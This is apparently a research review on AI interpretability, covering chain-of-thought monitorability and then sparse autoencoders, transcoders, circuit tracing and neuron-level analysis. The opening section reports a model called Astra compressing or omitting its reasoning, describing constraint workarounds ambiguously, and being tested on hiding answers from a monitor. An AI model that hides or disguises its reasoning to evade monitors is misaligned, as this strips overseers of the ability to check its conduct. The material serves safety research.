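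### Shorter and less legible reasoning

Most of the overall decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. Differences in wording contributed less. In coding tasks where the model could succeed only by getting around a constraint, Astra often described the workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous but does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

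The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models for the system card. It measured the length, in minutes, of competition mathematics problems that each model could solve 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. This was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. When Astra did write out its reasoning, AISI could generally understand it, but it was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

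Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. When AISI gave instructions about how to write the chain of thought, Astra followed them in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. Astra's control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning. If a model can change its written reasoning on request, that reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this increased control by directly grading chains of thought during training, and is still investigating.

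In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that they asked developers to evaluate and report this kind of change, and that under the EU's code of practice developers file that report with the EU's AI Office.

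The decline may be a side effect of making models better. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor will do, but together they led OpenAI to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done. According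 to the post, OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

Training might also make chains of thought easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. This made monitoring easier for all three models they tried, whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor through compression, training to get past a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. Because the reward doesn't use a monitor, it avoids teaching the model to fool one. However, a chain of thought that simply states the answer in advance also carries information about the output, so the reward cannot guarantee that the text gives the real reasons.

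### Which tasks still need written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues argue that some reasoning will probably stay visible because a transformer cannot do a long enough calculation without writing part of it down. Information passes through a fixed number of layers before the model produces a token, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. A model with 100 layers that can each do one step can do at most 100 steps in a row before it has to write a result and read it back. This limit applies only to steps that depend on one another, since a wide network can do many independent steps at once.

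The limit also depends on the architecture. A looped transformer runs information through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can perform more steps in a row. draganover cites a news report that Astra is built this way.

OpenAI tested the argument by giving Astra a programming task and a mathematics problem to solve in secret, with instructions to hide the numerical answer in the code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions caught it every time. The monitor checked specifically for irrelevant mathematics, and a more general one might have missed some cases. Still, this is good evidence that Astra could not do these calculations silently or disguise them as something else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited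 to tasks that need little reasoning.

The argument therefore applies to tasks with many steps that depend on earlier ones, such as a long proof or an elaborate plan that the model has not memorised. It does not apply to a task merely because people find it hard, since a model may recall the answer. It also does not apply to following a hint, which takes hardly any reasoning. This may be why models so often do not mention the hints they follow.

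Even when a task requires a long chain of thought, the text may not include everything that affected the answer. A model may have to write out a 50-step calculation, but a user's opinion could influence one of its choices without being mentioned. Fewer tasks also require written steps as models improve. Without written steps, GPT-5.6 Sol would usually fail a 20-minute competition problem and Astra would usually solve it, according to AISI's figures.

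## Decomposability: finding parts that have a meaning

Networks A and B are small enough for every neuron to have a clear meaning. Suppose x1 and x2 are the litres of water that two people pour into a one-litre jug. A's hidden neuron computes ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which is the room left in the jug. It is active when the inputs sum to less than 1. The output is 1 minus the room left. B's first neuron measures the total poured. Its second computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is the amount spilled, and is active when the inputs sum to more than 1. The output is the total minus the spill.

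Both networks compute how much water ends up in the jug, but A has no neuron for the spill and B has none for the room left. Their attribution scores did not show this difference. A readable explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another that behaves the same way.

### Neurons with several meanings

Finding meaningful parts is much harder in a large network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. The obvious parts are neurons, attention heads and layers, but neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span more than one layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one such *polysemantic* neuron, which responds to city names, date formats, programming-language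 tokens and proper names. Although some researchers argued in 2026 for reading neurons directly, most work since 2023 has looked for other parts.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in networks small enough to draw.

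Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement gives each feature an arrow at 120 degrees to the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores the sum of the arrows for the active features. To read a feature back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's arrow, adds the results and applies a ReLU.

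| Active features | Stored numbers | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the interference and the answer is exact. With two, both read back at half strength, and with three, they cancel out. Each arrow has a single meaning, but each stored number is polysemantic, meaning that it represents more than one feature. The second number is 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3.

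Storing features this way reduces error when they are rare. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the others. The alternative is to give two features a number each and always guess p for the third, which has an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle makes an error only when at least two features are active, with a total squared error of 0.5 for two and 3 for three, so its average is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. When p is 0.01, the average error is 0.0099 for the alternative and about 0.00015 for the triangle, which is about 65 times smaller. The triangle is better whenever p is below 1/3.

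Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained networks. They trained a network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, because they could not filter out the interference between features.

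In n dimensions, at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Still, Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work showing that noise or certain training penalties can also make a neuron polysemantic.

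### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in superposition, researchers have to recover the directions from its activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are 0. The decoder uses z to rebuild x. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe,

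z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

Training adjusts the tables of weights, E and D, and the lists of constants, b and c. Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction. The first term in the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. The user chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two.

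An autoencoder that has learned the three arrows of the triangle can rebuild the stored numbers x = (1, 0) exactly by setting feature 1 to 1. But with λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when feature 1 is 0.95, because the smaller penalty more than makes up for the slight error. The penalty therefore shrinks every activation. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

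The sparsity penalty can also create features that the original network doesn't have. When features 1 and 2 are both active, rebuilding (0.5, 0.87) exactly from their arrows takes two activations of 1, which adds a penalty of 2λ. One extra feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild it with a single activation of 1, which would add only λ. If the two features often occur together, training may produce a feature for the pair.

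Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens of text. Many features in large autoencoders go *dead*, meaning they stop activating. In the team's tests, up to 90% of features went dead without countermeasures, but only 7% did in the largest autoencoder, which used them.

The autoencoder does not supply meanings for its features, so researchers label a feature by looking at passages of text on which it is active, or by having a language model write a description. They can test the description by using it to predict the feature's activations on new text. A good description has to predict both when the feature is active and when it is not. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" fits all of those cases and got a high score from an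 automatic test, but it wrongly implies that the feature is active on every other use of the word.

Feature labels can be wrong even in a simple domain. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) plotted features' responses to every addition problem with numbers up to 99, and found that they had mislabelled some features when relying on samples of text. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Outside arithmetic, nobody can try every input, so similar mistakes are harder to find.

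### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a network, but it does not show how the network computed them. To explain that, researchers need to find a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The whole circuit is visible in network B, where the two neurons add up the inputs and the output layer subtracts the spill from the total.

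Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, built circuits from *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. If the same feature matters in ten layers, ten transcoders may each learn a copy of it, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

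ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over k ≤ ℓ of D(k→ℓ) × z(k)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the rebuilt MLP output at layer ℓ, z(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ. The cross-layer transcoder shortened the average path from the prompt to the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3, but the shorter path may leave out real steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen features that strengthened one another from layer to layer, but the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer.

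An *attribution graph* shows how the features combine on one prompt. Researchers make it as follows:

1. Replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder.
2. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, so that the final output is exactly right.
3. Fix the attention weights at the values they had on this prompt. The features now affect one another through simple weighted sums.
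4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to each later one, with a strength equal to the first feature's activation times the weight between them.
5. Remove the features and arrows that matter least to the output.
6. Group features with similar meanings by hand.

In network B at (2, 1), the arrows to the output would have strengths of 3 and −2, which are the conductance scores of its two neurons. In a language model, even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least important parts typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10, while the amount of behaviour explained fell by only 20%.

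### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, using 30 million features. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have used a direct link between Dallas and Austin learned in training.

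The graph showed both an indirect path from Dallas to Austin, through Texas, and a direct one. In the indirect path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of some capital. Together, the Texas features and the features promoting a capital activated features that promote "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the real model. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation, a stronger change than ablation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that promote naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

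They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence of the three because the proposed circuit predicted a specific new answer, whereas many kinds of damage could have stopped the model from answering "Austin".

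The method gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic added that working through a graph took a few hours, even for a short prompt.

Some of the failures have a known cause. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph linked the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but did not show how the model picked 1945. In another case, the model refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

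Other researchers can now run their own tests. Anthropic released software that makes attribution graphs for models with downloadable weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders.

### How to judge a decomposition

The easiest check is reconstruction, which can be measured by *explained variance*. This is 1 minus the ratio of the rebuilt activations' average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest cross-layer transcoder had a remaining error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features per token.

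A small reconstruction error can still remove something the model needs, so researchers also put the rebuilt activations into the model and measure how much its loss rises. A common score sets the loss with all the activations at zero to 0% and the original loss to 100%. GPT-4 with the 16-million-feature autoencoder scored 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12, for example, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18, which might undo much of the model's training. Gao and colleagues therefore worked out how much computing it would take to train a model with the same loss, and found that it was 10% of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

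A similar test replaces every MLP at once with cross-layer transcoders, without error terms to correct them. In an 18-layer model, this left the most likely next token unchanged in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

Neither check shows that the features have the right meanings, so researchers also switch a feature off (ablation) or turn it up (steering) and see whether the output changes as its label predicts. In network B at (2, 1), ablating the spill neuron raises the output from 1 to 3, as if the jug could hold everything. In network A, ablating the neuron for room left does nothing at (2, 1), because the neuron is already off, but raises the output from 0.7 to 1 at (0.3, 0.4). A single ablation can therefore miss a part that matters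 on other inputs. Steering shows its effect even at (2, 1), where raising the neuron's activation by 0.2 lowers the output to 0.8.

In language models, the predictions are only roughly accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on later features was 0.72. A change had reasonably similar effects in the replacement model and the real model one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. They also usually tested several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which favours the proposed circuit.

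### The case against sparse autoencoders

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found real features. Nobody has a list of a real network's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known ones. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four leading kinds of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

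They then trained autoencoders on two language models but kept part of each autoencoder random or close to random. These scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to outputs | 0.72 | 0.73 |

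Training still shaped part of each version. In one, each feature's direction could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, training has chosen a perpendicular component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector, which is enough to encode a good deal. Two other versions, which froze either the encoder or the decoder, also remained competitive, but training could still adjust the other half. The results show that the standard measures barely reward learned directions, but they don't show that those directions are meaningless.

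Randomising the language model itself gives a similar result. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that autoencoders often got similar scores for reconstruction and automatic descriptions whether the language model was trained or randomly initialised. Guided Backpropagation, a saliency method, failed the same check.

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including those that use tricks to get past a model's safety training. They compared a linear probe on the ordinary activations with probes that used only a few autoencoder features, and tested both on unfamiliar tricks. They expected the sparse probes to do better there, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick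 up accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, the ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations also did worse than one on the originals, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

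Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoder features sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

### Replies and improvements

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-request test did not measure the quality of the decomposition. Even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly into understandable features, a probe limited to a few of them might not work better on new data. The ordinary probe also had labelled examples of the concept it had to find, whereas an autoencoder learns without labels. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features to keep or remove by their meaning.

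Marks and colleagues took a classifier that relied on gender to classify short biographies and removed the features that appeared to represent gender. They didn't need labelled data that isolated gender to do this. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected, but maintained that the method could help where no such shortcut exists.

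A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that the decision had never been based on this experiment alone. Several other practical tests had failed, the team member said, and successes should have been easier to find if the features were as good as people had hoped. The objection weakens the argument that poor detection means poor features, since a model might not represent "harmful request" as a single concept, but it does not explain why the rebuilt activations had lost information that a simple probe could use.

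Both sides see a more modest role for sparse autoencoders in suggesting hypotheses for other methods to test. In the DeepMind project, for example, the team learned from the features that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before comparing the probes. Kantamneni and Engels found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws in data.

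Researchers have also worked on specific defects. Large dictionaries tend to split a general feature into narrow ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A narrow feature can also take over part of a general one, leaving the general one to represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Smith and colleagues report that *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which arrange features in a hierarchy from general to specific, substantially reduce this second problem. However, Matryoshka autoencoders were among the three types that recovered only 7–9% of the true features in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues.

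## Which parts to use: neurons, learned features or parts built in by training

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to interpret. In late 2026 several research groups argued that neurons are far easier to interpret than those researchers had thought. Others avoid the question by training networks to have interpretable parts from the start.

### The case for neurons

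The dispute began in October 2026, when Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, had helped find one of those examples. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

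Another example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as superposition and assumed that later neurons recovered the car from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, a better architecture should not have helped this much. Smaller versions also had neurons for broader concepts rather than arbitrary mixtures, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular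 kinds of car.

For language models, Cammarata's evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights. About 90% of its *neuron poles* seem to have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Negative activations are possible because each MLP neuron in Qwen and many other recent models computes two weighted sums, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a smooth relative of the ReLU:

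activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u is −2, it is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. Counting poles separately gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron that responds to French on one side and to recipes on the other counts as two clean poles. If the two sides of a neuron were independent, a 90% rate for poles would mean both sides were clean in only 81% of neurons.

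### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That same year, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model. The median score was 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

Part of the difference is that the 2023 studies looked at older or smaller models. Cammarata thinks architectural changes made to help deep layers learn have also made them easier to interpret.

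The tools have improved too. One of Qwen's neurons responds to the Titanic, and an automatic tool attributed several unrelated functions to it as well, based only on the text before each activation. On inspection, the neuron was often active because the next word was going to be "boat".

The definition of a single job has also become looser. Cammarata describes a pattern called *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The new audits need not count this against a neuron. A test based on prediction could still mark the same neuron as uninterpretable, because a description such as "the letters 'iy'" would fail to predict its activation on "do it yourself".

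The figure also depends on the audit's cutoff for ignoring weak activations. The Titanic neuron's weaker activations include stories about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata included a percentage because early readers of the essay wanted a rough number, but warns against relying on the exact value. The two percentages therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the networks themselves.

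Other researchers were sceptical. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field.

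Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to the Titanic can label it without knowing how the network detects the Titanic, or what the neuron does together with thousands of others. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Testing neurons and their descriptions

Three weeks after that article, Goodfire published measurements that partly address the complaint about a hunch. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

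They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%, so most of the expert neurons seem to have little effect on any given prediction.

As with GPT-4's autoencoder, this small rise in loss could mean a large drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a sparse autoencoder could miss half or more of a model's features while the loss rose by only a small fraction of a unit. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and no model could get below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable part of the loss is then 0.3, and a 2.9% rise in the total adds 0.058, increasing the avoidable part by almost a fifth.

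To find out what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped its activations into *modes*, each with its own role in the computation. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

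Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each in ordinary language. A second model, which saw the description, had to use it in several ways:

- *Detection.* It judged whether the neuron would be active somewhere in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* It predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions into the network in place of the silenced neuron recovered 73% of the recoverable damage.
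- *Writing.* It wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is fairly easy when the comparison text is random, because even a vague description such as "places in the western United States" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones. Passages about Utah would make the test harder, because the vague description would predict an activation on them and a precise one would not.

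The simulation result is a share of the damage that a simulation could have repaired, which may be less than the total damage. If silencing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and a perfect simulation could undo 8 of them, recovering 73% would undo about 5.8. The result also covers only strong activations and the damage from silencing one neuron. If simulations based on the descriptions replaced all the neurons at once, small errors in thousands of descriptions might add up, as errors did when cross-layer transcoders replaced every MLP.

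The writing test is good evidence that a description has found something that drives the neuron. It can't show that nothing else does.

### What neurons write to the output

Someone can know when a neuron is active without knowing what it does. At (2, 1), both hidden neurons in network B are active, and both respond to the sum of the inputs. Only the output weights, 1 and −1, show that the first neuron adds water to the jug and the second takes away the spill.

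Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, therefore interpreted neurons by what they add to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the prompts, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

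In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This addresses the worry that a neuron's output is an arbitrary mixture, but it does not explain why the neuron was active. Fully explaining the "John" neuron would also require showing how it detects both the software and the Gospel.

Shone and Dunlap tested two other reasons for avoiding neurons. One is that a concept's representation can change from layer to layer, so a researcher would need a new dictionary for each layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The other reason is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Shone and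 Dunlap's companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

The research group Transluce had described circuits made of neurons a year earlier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features of sparse autoencoders. Its method uses gradients to find the neurons that matter to a behaviour. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, the method found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the answer.

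Anthropic's researchers had found a similar step from Dallas to Texas, but they first had to train transcoders with 30 million features. A neuron circuit needs no such training. It also avoids one source of error, because the neurons are parts of the real network rather than an approximate replacement.

### How many neurons, and on which texts?

A network can have readable neurons but use too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured the fewest neurons each model could keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%.

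Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other families of ordinary, or dense, models showed the same trend:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
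|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one second per label, reading 286,000 labels would take more than three days for a single token, so clean neurons would not make a large language model simulable. Transluce's circuit has only about 100 neurons because it only has to control one narrow behaviour, while keeping the model's predictions nearly unchanged on ordinary text takes 286,000.

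The count also corrects Goodfire's figure of 7.8%, which excluded their model's shared expert. This expert runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With it included, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also look more selective than they are, because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. For example, a neuron that receives mostly legal terms will seem to respond only to legal terms. In two such models, inneratom-ai ignored the router and grouped the same tokens by similarity, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. So much of the apparent selectivity in these models came from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the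 choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and is now preparing a test of Cammarata's 90%.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports more direct evidence against the idea that each neuron represents a single concept. Even the neurons that mattered most to a particular concept consistently responded to others. Within a neuron, each concept tended to have its own range of activation, with little overlap. If a neuron's strongest activations correspond to one concept and its moderate ones to another, a study that looks mainly at strong activations will overstate how specific the neuron is to one concept. Tigges and colleagues reply in effect that weak activations have little influence on the output, but their evidence is the average rise in loss.

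An average over ordinary text may also miss the cases that matter most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of studying a network's parts is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet. testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying the methods on gibberish, malicious prompts, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and tokens known to trigger odd behaviour. The post also proposes testing whether an explanation of the neurons predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. None of the results above meets that standard, since they mostly predict the neurons' activity.

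### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Barez and colleagues note that methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. The success of sparse autoencoders therefore does not prove that networks use superposition.

Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both sides may be right about different parts of the network. On this view, a well-trained model near its full capacity compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the 36,864 MLP neurons across 12 layers all write to a stream of 768 numbers, so their output directions have to overlap.

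Linsefors gives three further reasons. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. There is also some evidence from a method that splits a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components than neurons in the MLPs, whereas we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

This seems plausible, but the argument about noise relies partly on small artificial models, and the last reason depends on whether the method finds all the components. If Linsefors is right, neurons would be the natural parts to use in an MLP, and sparse autoencoders would still be useful for reading the residual stream.

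### Concept bottlenecks

Developers can train a network to have meaningful parts instead of looking for them after training. The simplest design is a *concept bottleneck*, a layer in which each number stands for a concept people chose in advance. A bird classifier might first estimate wing colour and beak shape, then choose a species using only those estimates.

Training such a network requires labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. The loss has one part for errors in the concepts and one for errors in the answer. If the last step is a weighted sum, a person can see exactly how much each concept contributed.

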